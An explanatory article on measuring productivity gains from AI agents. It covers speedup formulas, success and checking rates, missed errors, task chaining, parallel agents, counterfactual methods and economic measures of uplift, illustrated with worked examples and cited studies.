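# Productivity gains from AI agents: why they range from marginal to several-fold

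## What an AI agent is and how a productivity gain is measured

An AI agent is a computer system that plans and carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser, with little human supervision. Most current agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They came into wide use in 2025, first among software developers, and researchers have since tried to measure how much more people get done with them. Some studies find that people work more slowly with AI, some find gains barely visible in a firm's accounts, and others find that people finish tasks in a small fraction of the usual time.

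Reported gains vary partly because agents help with some tasks and some workers far more than others, and partly because researchers measure productivity differently. One researcher times a single task, while another counts a company's finished products. Both also have to estimate what the same people would have done without AI, which nobody can observe.

### One bug, fixed with an assistant and with an agent

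For example, an online shop's checkout page might have a small fault that makes it reject a valid discount code. A customer complains, and someone at the company records the fault as an "issue", an entry in the programmers' shared list of jobs.

A developer with an AI assistant still takes every step of fixing the bug herself, though the assistant shortens some of them. She finds the file that handles discounts, reads it, and works out that the program compares two dates in different time zones. As she types the correction, the assistant suggests the rest of the line, and she accepts or ignores the suggestion. She may also paste an error message into a chat window to get an explanation. Then she runs the tests, saves the change as a "commit" (a bundle of related edits with a short description) and opens a "pull request", a request for her colleagues to review the change and merge it into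 the shared code.

With an agent, she assigns the issue to the system much as she would assign it to a colleague. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, describe this process for the agent from GitHub, the site where many developers store and share code. The agent starts up on a machine in the cloud, finds the relevant code, edits it, runs the tests and puts its commits into a draft pull request. The developer gets a notification, reads the proposed change, and either merges it or asks for revisions. She gives an instruction at the start and checks the result at the end, and in between she can do something else or set a second agent to work on another bug.

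Many tools fall between these two cases. Demirer and colleagues distinguish agents that work alongside a developer, who watches and approves their edits in real time, from agents that run alone until they have finished. Some products, including Claude Code and Codex, can do both, so which kind they are depends on the size of the task and how closely the person supervises. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes and Matricon, 2026) compares agents with older tools by their output. Code completion helps a developer write code, while an agent can produce a whole pull request from a description of the task. Agents have also spread to other office work. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) contrasts chatbot exchanges, which are often short and self-contained, with agents that can work independently for minutes or hours.

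*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent more formally as a model plus a "harness", the software around the model that supplies it with information, carries out the actions it proposes and handles memory and errors. The agent pursues a delegated task inside a digital workspace, and someone or something checks the result against the requirements. For the discount bug, the workspace is the shop's code, and a test that now accepts the discount code is part of the evidence. The definition includes systems that only answer questions, so long as a person delegates the answering and checks the answer. That is too wide for studying productivity, where the number of steps handed over matters because it determines how much of the person's own time the work still takes.

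Handing steps over to an agent can make the resulting work harder to understand. *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025) compared GitHub Copilot, used as an assistant, with an agent called OpenHands. The agent raised the share of tasks that users solved correctly and reduced their effort, but 55% of participants said they understood the assistant's output better. A developer who does not understand a fix has to spend time working it out before she can safely merge it, which reduces the productivity gain.

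### Speedup, time saved and change in output

Speedup is the time a task takes without AI divided by the human time it takes with AI. If fixing the discount bug takes two hours by hand but half an hour of instructing and reviewing with an agent, the speedup is 4x. A speedup below 1x means the person is slower with AI. The agent's running time does not count unless the person sits and waits for it, which makes the human time hard to record. Developers in the second productivity trial by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, said they struggled to report their hours because they often worked on something unrelated while an agent ran.

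Two other measures describe the same gain. Time saved is the share by which the human time falls. Change in output is how much more a person finishes in the same number of hours. The conversions are short:

speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − time saved)

change in output = speedup − 1

A task that takes 19% longer with AI takes 1.19 times as long, so the work goes at 1 ÷ 1.19, or 0.84x, the old speed. A task that takes 18% less time takes 0.82 of the old time, and 1 ÷ 0.82 is 1.22x. A task that takes 75% less time takes a quarter of the old time, which is 4x.

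| Change in human time | Speedup | Output in the same hours |
|---|---|---|
| 19% longer | 0.84x | 16% less |
| no change | 1x | the same |
| 18% less | 1.22x | 22% more |
| 23% less | 1.3x | 30% more |
| 50% less | 2x | twice as much |
| 75% less | 4x | four times as much |
| 92% less | 13x | thirteen times as much |

The last column holds only if the person fills the freed time with more work of the same kind. That isn't possible when no such work exists, for example when a shop has only one faulty discount code to fix rather than four.

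Time saved can't exceed 100%, so large differences in speedup can look small on that scale. Going from 75% to 92% less time more than triples the speedup, from 4x to 12.5x. The word "faster" is also ambiguous. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas's running review of the research, reports that developers with an early version of Copilot completed a set coding task 55.8% faster. That is a 2.26x speedup if "faster" means less time, but 1.56x if it means a higher rate of work.

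The overall speedup has to be calculated from total time, because averaging the speedups on individual tasks can be misleading. Suppose a developer has two tasks that would each take an hour by hand. With AI she does one in six minutes (10x), but the other goes wrong and takes two hours (0.5x). The average of the two speedups is 5.25x, but she has spent two hours and six minutes on two hours' worth of work, so she was slightly slower overall (0.95x).

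The size of a gain in output also depends on what is counted. Imas summarises three experiments with nearly 5,000 developers at large companies, in which access to an AI coding tool raised completed pull requests by 26%, commits by 14% and builds (automated assemblies of the program for testing) by 38%. All three figures cover the same developers and the same tool. The 26% figure became the headline because the researchers, reasonably, chose pull requests as their preferred measure.

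### Task, job, firm, economy

A productivity gain can appear in a single task, a person's whole job, a firm, or the economy. A figure measured at one of these levels is nearly always misleading when applied to another.

To measure the gain on a task, a researcher compares the minutes spent on one piece of work with a clear end, such as the discount bug. A job consists of many tasks, and AI may speed up only some of them. As Imas points out, a developer who writes code twice as fast still waits for reviews, attends meetings and coordinates with teammates. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with an agent at 4x and four hours in meetings at 1x. In eight hours this person does what would have taken twenty, sixteen of coding and four of meetings, so the speedup for the day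 is 2.5x. Even that overstates the gain, because people often use agents for extras they would otherwise have skipped, such as a useful tool nobody needed.

A firm's gain depends on what happens to the work after the worker finishes it. The repaired checkout page earns the shop nothing until a colleague has reviewed the change and the company has released it. If agents produce fixes faster than reviewers can read them, the fixes pile up. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar pattern in the records of several hundred companies. Code output rose after firms adopted agents, but the number of finished projects showed no statistically significant rise.

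Economy-wide productivity averages the firms that gain with all those that do not. Computer and mathematical occupations make up 7.6% of US employment, according to a study in Imas's review. If everyone in them produced 20% more, and if every US worker contributed equally to output, national output would rise by about 1.5%. Some of a firm's gain may also come at a competitor's expense, as when a better sales chatbot draws customers from a rival shop. Researchers also tend to study jobs where large gains looked plausible from the start, so it would be a mistake to extend their results to workers in other jobs, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist.

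We also can't infer the gains on individual tasks from a company-wide average. If agents give a 4x speedup on a task that takes up 5% of a firm's working hours, the firm saves 3.75% of its hours. It would save the same amount if AI cut the time spent on every task by 3.75%. National figures are even harder to interpret because they mix AI with everything else that affects an economy. Measured productivity can also fall in the early years of a new technology while firms put their effort into training and reorganisation, a pattern that economists call the productivity J-curve.

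### Estimating what would have happened without AI

Each of these measures depends on what researchers call the counterfactual, which is how long the task would have taken, or how much the firm would have produced, without AI. No one can observe it. Once a developer has fixed the discount bug with an agent in half an hour, she can't fix it for the first time without one.

One way to measure the gain is to have a person or a model estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. Epoch AI, a research institute, used language models to make such estimates for AI-assisted software work. It describes the estimates as noisy and treats them as an upper bound on the time saved. Without AI, engineers would have built less or built something different, so the time needed to produce all the same code by hand includes hours that nobody would have spent.

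Another way to measure a productivity gain is to compare people who use AI with people who do not. This comparison is open to selection effects, which are biases that arise because the people, tasks or firms in each group did not end up there by chance. If developers give agents the easy bugs and keep the hard ones, the bugs that agents handle will take less time on average even if the agents save no time.

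That bias makes AI look better than it is, but selection can also make it look worse. In METR's second trial, 30% to 50% of the developers said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. This kept the tasks AI would have helped with most out of the study, and METR concluded that its estimate was probably too low. To judge the direction of the bias, one has to know who selected the sample and what they expected from AI.

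A randomised experiment deals with selection by assigning AI access at random. For example, a coin toss decides, for each bug on a developer's list, whether she may use AI. With enough bugs, the hard ones fall about equally on both sides, and the difference in average time is the effect of AI. Researchers can randomise tasks, people or whole teams. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR's first trial, developers defined every task before it was randomised, so that having AI could not change what counted as the task. Randomisation can still be undermined if people refuse to take part, or if they drop tasks they dislike after assignment. One developer in METR's second trial completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Randomising people instead of tasks would ease the second problem, but METR expects it to worsen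 the first and make a real effect harder to detect.

Companies rarely adopt software at random, so economists often estimate its effect on firms using staggered difference-in-differences. This method compares the change in firms that have adopted a tool with the change over the same months in firms that have not yet adopted it. For example, if one firm starts using agents in March and its developers complete 25% more pull requests by June, while a similar firm that will adopt in September sees a 5% rise, the estimated effect is the difference, 20 percentage points.

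The method uses the second firm to estimate what would have happened at the first firm without the tool, which assumes that both would otherwise have followed similar paths. If the March firm bought agents because it was about to launch a big new product, its pull requests would have risen anyway, and the method would wrongly attribute that rise to the agents. Chen and Stratton defend the assumption by pointing out that the security checks, legal approval and pilot runs involved in purchasing take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that plausibly have little to do with how fast the firm is growing. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) uses the same method on open-source projects, dating adoption from the first pull request that an agent produced.

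A developer recorded as a non-adopter may be using another AI tool privately. If so, the comparison group has received part of the treatment, and the measured gain is too small. This problem gets worse as AI spreads. Demirer and colleagues avoid it by matching each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier. Other changes during that year could affect the estimate, so they test for this by running the same comparison on coding tools that contain no AI.

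These methods have produced widely varying results. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reports a 19% slowdown among experienced open-source developers. Imas cites a survey of finance chiefs that found labour productivity gains of 0.4% to 0.8%. The firms that Chen and Stratton followed produced 20% to 30% more code, and METR's technical staff had time savings of as much as 13x on tasks they gave to a coding agent.

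## One task: how success rate and checking time set the gain

A developer who tries an agent first always spends time writing the instruction and checking the result. If the agent fails, she also spends the time it takes to do the task herself.

Call the time by hand H, the checking time o (which includes instructing the agent) and the success rate p. With probability p she spends only o. With probability 1 − p she spends o and then H. On average that comes to:

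T = o + (1 − p)H

speedup = H ÷ T

The tasks in this table are invented.

| Task | By hand (H) | Checking (o) | Success rate (p) | Average time with agent (T) | Speedup | Ceiling (H ÷ o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fix, weak agent | 1 h | 0.4 h | 20% | 1.2 h | 0.83x | 2.5x |
| New feature, weak agent | 4 h | 0.5 h | 30% | 3.3 h | 1.2x | 8x |
| New feature, strong agent | 4 h | 0.5 h | 80% | 1.3 h | 3.1x | 8x |
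| Moving a program to a new system, strong agent | 20 h | 1 h | 90% | 3 h | 6.7x | 20x |

On the small fix the agent slows her down, because she spends 24 minutes on every attempt and still does four out of five fixes by hand. An attempt is worthwhile only if the time it saves on average, pH, is more than o, so the success rate must exceed o ÷ H. That threshold is 40% for the small fix and 12.5% for the new feature, so an agent that succeeds 30% of the time is worth trying on the feature.

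Even if the agent never fails, she still has to check its work, so the speedup can't exceed H ÷ o, and only faster checking can raise that limit. The speedup grows fastest as the success rate nears 100%. On the new feature, raising the success rate from 80% to 90% lifts the speedup from 3.1x to 4.4x, and going from 90% to 100% lifts it to 8x.

The 20-hour job has the highest ceiling because its checking time is only twice the feature's, although the job is five times as long. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) doubts that checking time grows this slowly. Liang models a task as a string of decisions, and for a fixed share of them the agent cannot guess what the person wants. The person has to specify those decisions, inspect part of the output and correct mistakes, and this work grows in proportion to the length of the task. A better agent lowers the human effort per decision, but a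 task twice as long still takes about twice the effort. Liang admits that this result follows almost directly from the assumptions. One of them fails when a machine can do the checking, as when an automatic test confirms that the shop's checkout page now accepts the discount code.

Long tasks also tend to have lower success rates. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a human expert needs for the task. A 90% success rate on a 20-hour task with one hour of checking is hard to achieve. The section on tests of agents gives measured rates.

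### OpenAI's version of the calculation

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) does a similar calculation with real assignments. GDPval is OpenAI's test of AI models on reports, spreadsheets, slides and other work supplied by experienced professionals in 44 occupations. On the 220 tasks in the calculation, an expert needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review a model's version. GPT-5, the strongest of the four OpenAI models included, took about 4.5 minutes per task, and graders preferred its work to the expert's 39% of the time. Trying GPT-5 once and then redoing failures takes an average of 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, a speedup of 1.12x. The older GPT-4o, with a 12.5% success rate, gave 0.87x, a slowdown. If only the model's running time counts, GPT-5 is 90x faster than the expert.

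The formula has the same structure as the one above, but the inputs differ. Patwardhan and colleagues add the model's running time, which hardly matters at 4.5 minutes. They leave out the time a person needs to write the instructions, and GDPval's instructions are unusually complete. When they cut the instructions to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse. Someone delegating her own work would have to write a full brief or accept more failures. But their review time comes from graders who had to learn somebody else's assignment and rank at least two versions of the work. Someone checking a draft of her own task would probably be quicker.

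The 39% success rate also depends on a strict standard, since a draft can lose to the expert's version and still be usable. When other experts reviewed the losing GPT-5 drafts, their most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If people redid only the drafts in those last two categories, the success rate would be about 82% and the speedup about 2.2x.

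The calculation multiplies the average failure rate by the average task length, which overstates the gain because GDPval's models lost more often on long tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds on a one-hour task and fails on a seven-hour one. Multiplying the averages gives two hours of rework per task, but the true average is three and a half.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates the two extremes instead of guessing how long a failed draft takes to fix. GPT-5's speedup is 1.12x if every failure means starting again and 3.56x if every failure is trivial to fix. The upper figure is GDPval's own H ÷ o ceiling. A perfect model that answered instantly would raise it only to 3.7x, so models much better than GPT-5 would meet the same limit unless people also reviewed their work faster.

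### Mistakes that get past the check

So far the developer notices every failure. Suppose instead that she misses a mistake in a share e of attempts, and that each missed mistake later costs C hours to put right. The expected time becomes:

T = o + (1 − p − e)H + eC

In the new-feature example with the strong agent, p is 80%. If she catches only half of the 20% that go wrong, and each missed mistake adds ten hours, T is 0.5 + 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.9 hours, and the speedup drops from 3.1x to 2.1x. If each missed mistake added 31 hours, the agent would save no time.

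Her time records would show the opposite. Until the mistakes come to light, she has spent only 0.9 hours per feature, a 4.4x speedup, because she has not redone the work containing the mistakes she missed. A study that stops timing when she hands in the work would find that checking badly made her faster.

People often miss errors when they check an AI's work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants working with an agent got the wrong result in one of nine attempts at one task, five of ten at another and ten of twelve at a third. Many looked mainly at the final output rather than the record of the agent's steps. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors. The samples are small and the tasks unusual, so neither result gives a value of e for ordinary office work, but an e of zero looks unrealistic.

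C can be very large. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a case at Lovable, a service that builds apps from written descriptions. Its agent wrote an access check with the logic reversed, so it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 apps went live with the fault, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

The time spent checking and the number of missed mistakes also depend on each other. Lijo models checking as a search in which each extra minute finds less than the one before. If a mistake takes five minutes to find on average, five minutes of checking catches 63% of mistakes and ten minutes catches 86%. A sensible person keeps checking until another minute would save less than a minute of later work on average. In this model, a better agent shortens her check but leaves the same share of finished work with a mistake in it, until the agent is so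 reliable that she can stop checking altogether. If a mistake takes ten minutes to repair when she finds it and ten hours to deal with when she misses it, she can stop checking once the agent's error rate falls to about 0.85%.

Someone who trusts the agent too much stops checking earlier. On the same figures, a person who believes a fairly unreliable agent makes a tenth as many mistakes as it does saves about 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall. Lijo tested the idea by having one AI model review another's financial briefs, 30% of which contained a planted error. When the reviewer's instructions gave the true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When they gave a rate of 3%, the reviewer checked nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The experiment covers a single AI reviewer whose instructions gave the price of each check and each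 mistake, so it can't show how much people would cut back on checking.

Workers may have a reason to check too little even when they judge the agent correctly. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who weighs her own effort against her own losses from failure, while the employer may lose much more. In this model, a small difference in checking skill can move a worker abruptly from careful checking to none. The employer gets better work from those who check well and may get worse work than before from those who don't. This theoretical result gives one reason why the same agent could improve one employee's output and damage a colleague's.

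### Chaining: several steps, one check

A long task usually consists of steps, and a person can check the agent's work after each one or let it run to the end. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory of this choice. It defines an AI chain as a run of consecutive steps that the agent completes with a human checking only the last output. In their example, a data scientist defines a business question, finds the data, builds the analysis, drafts a report and presents it. She could do the first and last steps herself, have the agent do the middle three, and check only the draft report. That saves two checks, but the agent has to get three steps right in a row.

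A task with five one-hour steps illustrates the trade-off. Suppose checking after each step takes 0.2 hours per check, while a single check at the end takes 0.3 hours. If a step fails its own check, the person redoes that hour of work. If the final check fails, she redoes all five hours.

| Reliability per step | Check every step | One check at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.25 h (4x) | 1.43 h (3.5x) |
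| 99% | 1.05 h (4.8x) | 0.55 h (9.2x) |

If the person checks only once, at the end, a 95% success rate per step means the agent completes all five steps only 77% of the time, so she often has to repeat five hours of work. At 99% per step, the whole run succeeds 95% of the time, and checking once is much faster than checking every step. The two methods take equal time at a success rate of about 96%. Going from 95% to 99% barely changes the speedup for someone who checks every step, because the five checks take an hour and cap the gain at 5x. Someone who also switches from checking every step to checking once goes from a 4x speedup to 9.2x.

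Demirer, Horton and colleagues assume that a person whose agent fails tries again until it succeeds. The expected time is then the checking time divided by the chance that the whole chain works. Even at 95%, a single check is faster, taking 0.39 hours for a speedup of nearly 13x, against 4.8x for checking every step. This assumes that attempts are independent, but an agent that has misunderstood the assignment may well fail the same way again. Retrying also takes a lot of time when success is rare. In the GDPval calculation, Patwardhan and colleagues found that repeated attempts raised GPT-5's speedup from 1.12x to 1.39x but cut GPT-4o's from 0.87x to 0.46x.

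Chaining can make it sensible to give an agent a step it is bad at. In one of the theory's examples, the first of three steps takes 25 minutes by hand and 25 minutes to check, so delegating it alone saves no time. The second takes 6 minutes by hand, and the agent succeeds at it only 30% of the time. The agent does the third well, and a person can check it in 4 minutes. (The paper gives no units; minutes are illustrative.) If the firm decides step by step, the person does the first two steps and the total is 35.4 minutes. If the agent does all three, only about one run in four succeeds, but a failed run takes only 4 minutes to check, and the expected total is 15.6 minutes.

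The order of the steps matters too. In another example, two steps suit the agent and two don't. When they alternate, the fastest plan uses no AI and takes 28 minutes. When the two suitable steps are adjacent, the agent can do both with one check, and the job takes about 24 minutes. So two jobs with the same share of work that suits AI can gain different amounts. Gains may also come in jumps, because better AI does little for a firm until it becomes worthwhile to give the agent a longer chain of steps.

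There is some evidence that people already work this way. Demirer, Horton and colleagues combined Anthropic's records of which tasks people give to its AI models with two sets of ordered work steps, one documented by practitioners and one ordered by a language model. In both sets, the steps that AI carried out were next to one another far more often than they would be by chance. This supports the theory's account of where people use AI, but it doesn't measure the time they save.

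Long chains need very reliable steps. Liang calculates that an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake in only 36.6% of attempts. To keep each unchecked stretch at least 80% reliable, a person would have to check every 22 steps, or every 223 steps if the agent got each step right 99.9% of the time. The theory also assumes that a final check takes no longer after a long chain than after a short one, and that it catches every mistake. But a checker may not be able to tell from a polished report that the agent fetched the wrong data three steps earlier, so a longer chain may also raise e.

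### Running agents in parallel

Elapsed time, unlike checking time, includes the minutes when the agent works alone. Suppose a task takes a developer an hour by hand. With an agent, it takes 10 minutes of her attention and 50 minutes of unattended running. If she waits for the agent, the task still takes an hour, so the speedup is 1x in elapsed time and 6x in active time.

She gets the 6x gain only if she uses the 50 minutes for something else, such as starting more agents. With six running, she can finish six tasks an hour, but a seventh would have to wait for her. Running agents in parallel therefore lets her reach the H ÷ o ceiling but does not raise it. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, worked out the same limit for people who control several robots. Their "fan-out", the number of robots one person can run, is the attention time plus the unattended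 time, divided by the attention time.

They also pointed out that attention per robot goes up as the number of robots grows, since the operator has to remember what each one is doing. If the developer needs 15 minutes per task when she juggles several agents, she finishes four tasks an hour instead of six. She also needs enough separate tasks to hand out. METR notes that its first trial may have understated AI's effect because developers did one issue at a time. The section on usage logs covers how many agents people actually run at once.

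Parallel work also creates queues. *When Should AI Agents Ask* (2026) models several agents that share one person's attention, where each answer to one agent delays the tasks waiting behind it. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses queueing theory to show that the average wait can grow even while the average human time per task falls.

For example, suppose tasks reach one person at random, averaging four every five hours. By hand, each takes exactly an hour, and their formula gives an average wait of two hours before she starts on a task. With an agent, she checks each result in 0.4 hours, but one in twenty later comes back and needs eight hours of repair. Her average time per task falls from 1 hour to 0.8, yet the average wait rises from 2 hours to 4.1, because one long repair delays every task behind it. Bartolucci and Vivo also find that a reviewer with a long queue has good reason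 to check less, which lets more mistakes through and sends more work back to the queue. Finding out whether firms see such delays would require their work records.

### What the formulas leave out

A person takes time to learn which tasks to give an agent and how to describe them, so her early o may be much higher than her later one. Doing the work by hand can also make her better at other tasks, including checking, so using an agent to save four hours today could leave her worse at checking next year. The chaining theory leaves out this kind of learning.

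The formulas treat a result as either usable or not, so a report better than the one she would have written counts the same as one that barely passes. The formulas also assume that her own work is sound, whereas Huang and colleagues allow for the possibility that the person fails too. If she makes mistakes by hand, a fair comparison also counts in H the time they take up later.

Gains measured only in human time leave out the cost of running agents. METR has proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports values between $0 and $3,300 for six models that tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Above those budgets, human researchers were cheaper. The test did not include the newest models and measured agents working alone.

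Finally, the formulas overstate the gain on work that nobody would have done by hand. If an internal tool takes a developer one hour to build with an agent and would have taken her 20 hours without one, the formula gives a gain of 20x, though the tool may be worth only two hours of her time to the firm.

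## A whole job: why the same speedup gives three different answers

An agent that speeds up coding doesn't speed up the rest of a developer's job, and it may change how she spends her day. Suppose she spends half of an eight-hour day on coding and half on documents and meetings, and an agent makes the coding 4x as fast. She is now 1.6, 2 or 2.5 times as productive, depending on what you count.

### Old tasks, new tasks and value

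In a May 2026 note, METR traced the difference to three kinds of "uplift". The gain on old tasks is how much faster she could do the work she did before AI existed. The gain on new tasks is how much longer the work she does now would take without AI. New tasks are whatever she does on a typical day now that she can use AI, including work that doesn't involve it. The gain in value is how much more her output is worth for the same hours of work, after she has rearranged her day.

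In METR's example, an engineer writes four documents and four pull requests a day, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents. She keeps splitting her time equally, so she now writes four documents and eight pull requests. Her old day's work would take six hours with AI instead of eight, a gain of 33%. Her new day's work would take twelve hours without AI, so by that measure the gain is 50%.

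To calculate the gain in value, we need a rule for what documents and pull requests are worth together. METR takes the square root of their product, which rises from 4 to 5.66, or 41%. This is a simple case of a Cobb-Douglas function, which raises the amount of each kind of output to a power and multiplies the results. Someone maximising such a function spends a fixed share of her time on each kind of work, however fast either becomes, which is why the engineer still splits her day in half.

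In METR's more extreme example, a pull request takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI. The gains are then 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks.

| Half the day speeds up by | Gain on old tasks | Gain in value | Gain on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x (METR's first example) | 1.33x | 1.41x | 1.5x |
| 4x (the developer above) | 1.6x | 2x | 2.5x |
| 5x (METR's extreme example) | 1.67x | 2.24x | 3x |

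The developer with the 4x agent can do her four hours of coding in one, so she could finish her old day's work in five hours. If she still codes for four hours, she does twenty hours' worth of work in eight, as METR's researcher did. The researcher's 2.5x was therefore a gain on new tasks.

With a small speedup, the choice of measure hardly matters. If AI makes half the day 1.1x as fast, all three measures give a gain between 4.8% and 5%. The differences grow as the tools improve, so stating which measure is used matters far more in studies of agents than it did in studies of code completion.

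### Why the measures come in that order

METR argues that the gain on old tasks is at most the gain in value, which is at most the gain on new tasks, because the worker can choose how to spend her day. With the 4x agent, she could do 1.6 times as much of everything she did before, with 6.4 hours of other work and 1.6 hours of coding filling the day. She would choose a different mix only if she liked it at least as well, so her gain in value is at least 1.6x.

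The upper limit comes from an option she turned down before AI. Her new day contains coding that would take sixteen hours by hand, plus four hours of other work. She could have done 40% of each by hand in eight hours, with 6.4 hours of coding and 1.6 of other work. She chose to split her time evenly instead, so the even split was worth at least 40% of the new day. The new day is therefore worth at most 2.5 times the old one.

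Statisticians face the same problem when they measure inflation. If the day is a budget and the time each task takes is its price, AI cuts some prices. A Laspeyres index compares the cost of the old shopping basket at new and old prices, and a Paasche index does the same for the new basket. People buy more of what has become cheaper, so the old basket understates how much a price cut helps them and the new basket overstates it. The developer's old basket takes five hours instead of eight, a speedup of 1.6x, and her new one takes eight instead of twenty, a speedup of 2.5x. METR credits these bounds on the gain to the economist Konüs, who published them in 1924.

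The proof relies on some assumptions. One, from *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026), the mathematical companion to METR's note, is that value rises in proportion to output, so doubling all output doubles its value. Often it doesn't, because a second report on the same subject is usually worth less than the first. If doubling all the developer's output makes it only 41% more valuable, her gain in value drops from 2x to 1.41x, which is below her gain on old tasks.

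One can avoid this by measuring value in time, asking how many more hours she would have needed without AI to do equally well. But "equally well" could mean as well as on her old day or on her new one, and without proportional value the two can give different answers. Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord criticised METR's assumptions about how people value output. METR's economists replied that they had simplified but that their main point holds more broadly. Their reply is partly right. The old-task figure is still a lower bound on the gain measured from the old day, and the new-task figure is still an upper bound on the gain measured from the new day, but because those gains can differ, the two figures no longer bound a single number.

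The ranking also assumes that people know where AI helps them and act on it. METR lists several ways this assumption can fail, some of which could reverse the ranking. Suppose a developer used to split her eight-hour day evenly between writing tests and debugging. An agent doubles her speed at writing tests and does nothing for debugging, but she believes the opposite, so she now spends seven hours debugging with it and one hour on tests. Her gain is 1.33x on her old tasks but only 1.13x on her new ones. People may also use a tool that does not yet help them because they expect to get better with it. And there is no agreed way to divide a job into tasks.

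The measure a study produces depends on who picked the tasks and when. Cunningham (2026) notes in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* that most developers in METR's first trial were not yet using AI when they listed their tasks, so the result is close to the gain on old tasks. Developers who already use AI list different work, so repeating the same experiment a year later measures something slightly different.

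### Tasks people do only because AI made them cheap

METR uses "Cadillac task" for a task that a person does only because AI has made it quick, and that adds much less value than the time saved suggests. Cunningham compares this to a Cadillac that suddenly costs the same as a Toyota. Someone who was going to buy a Toyota gets a nicer car but has not saved the price of a Cadillac.

Suppose a developer can think of five internal tools like the one described earlier, each needing twenty hours by hand and one with an agent. The best would be worth ten hours of her ordinary work to the firm, and the others six, three, two and one. None is worth building by hand. With the agent, she builds all five in five hours of a 40-hour week and spends the other 35 hours as before.

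Her gain on old tasks is zero, because she built no tools before. Her gain on new tasks is 3.4x, because the week's work would have taken 135 hours by hand. Her gain in value is about 1.4x, because the tools are worth 22 hours of ordinary work and she did 35 hours of other work, for a total of 57 hours' worth in a 40-hour week. The new-task measure counts 19 hours saved on every tool, including the one that was barely worth an hour.

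Cunningham and Whitfill show the same thing with a demand curve, which plots how many tools she would build depending on how long each one takes. The true gain is the area under the curve between the old time per tool and the new one. The gain on old tasks replaces that area with a rectangle as wide as the number of tools she built before, and the gain on new tasks uses the number she builds now. If she built almost none before and builds many now, the second rectangle can overstate the gain by any factor.

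One of the two authors started building personal apps once an AI model could produce a working one in a single attempt. Each app took minutes instead of months, but they judge the gain in value modest because he had hardly built any apps before, even after earlier tools made it easier. Cunningham gives a similar example from his own research. Suppose he spends five minutes a day having ChatGPT do literature reviews that would have taken him eight hours. On the new-task measure, he does about sixteen hours' work in an eight-hour day, though he would never have spent eight hours a day on literature reviews.

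He also compares AI to a machine that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. Most people spend about 0% of their income on gold, so judged by what they bought before, the machine is nearly worthless. If they then start spending 1% of their income on gold, their new purchases would have cost about twice their income at the old prices, and the machine seems to have doubled their wealth.

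But if nobody built a tool by hand, that shows the tool was worth less than twenty hours, not that it was worth little. A tool worth eighteen hours that takes one hour to build is a gain of seventeen hours. And someone who couldn't program may have gone without even a very valuable tool. Whether Cadillac tasks are mostly trivial depends on the particular tasks.

Cunningham and Whitfill suspect that such tasks are common and partly explain why workers report feeling 2 to 10 times as productive while national growth stays modest. Windfall Trust finds this more convincing than the usual explanations, measurement error and slow adoption. The direct evidence so far is mostly anecdotal. Cunningham suggests ways to test the idea, such as asking people which tasks they would choose with and without AI, or requiring a tedious five-minute puzzle before each AI task to see which tasks they drop.

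### How easily one kind of work makes up for another

METR chose the Cobb-Douglas rule for a simple example. Other rules give different gains in value for the same speedup, depending mainly on how well more of one kind of work makes up for less of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 0, extra code is useless without the documents and meetings that go with it. At 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, having too little of either reduces value, but more of the other can partly make up for it. Well above 1, extra code is nearly as good as the work it displaces.

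Functions that keep this number constant are called CES functions, for "constant elasticity of substitution". If the person divides her time in the best way both before and after AI arrives, Cunningham's formula for her gain is:

U = [b g^(s−1) + (1−b)]^(1/(s−1))

Here U is the gain in value, b is the share of her working time that the sped-up tasks took before AI, g is the speedup on those tasks, and s is the elasticity of substitution. At s = 0 the formula becomes Amdahl's law from computer science, 1 ÷ (1 − b + b ÷ g), which is the gain on old tasks. At s = 1 the formula divides by zero, but its value approaches g^b as s approaches 1.

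For a job in which AI speeds up half the work, this gives:

| Elasticity (s) | Gain at 4x | Hours a day then spent on the sped-up half | Gain at 100x | Hours a day then spent on the sped-up half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6x | 1.6 | 1.98x | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.78x | 2.7 | 3.3x | 0.7 |
| 1 | 2x | 4 | 10x | 4 |
| 2 | 2.5x | 6.4 | 50.5x | 7.9 |

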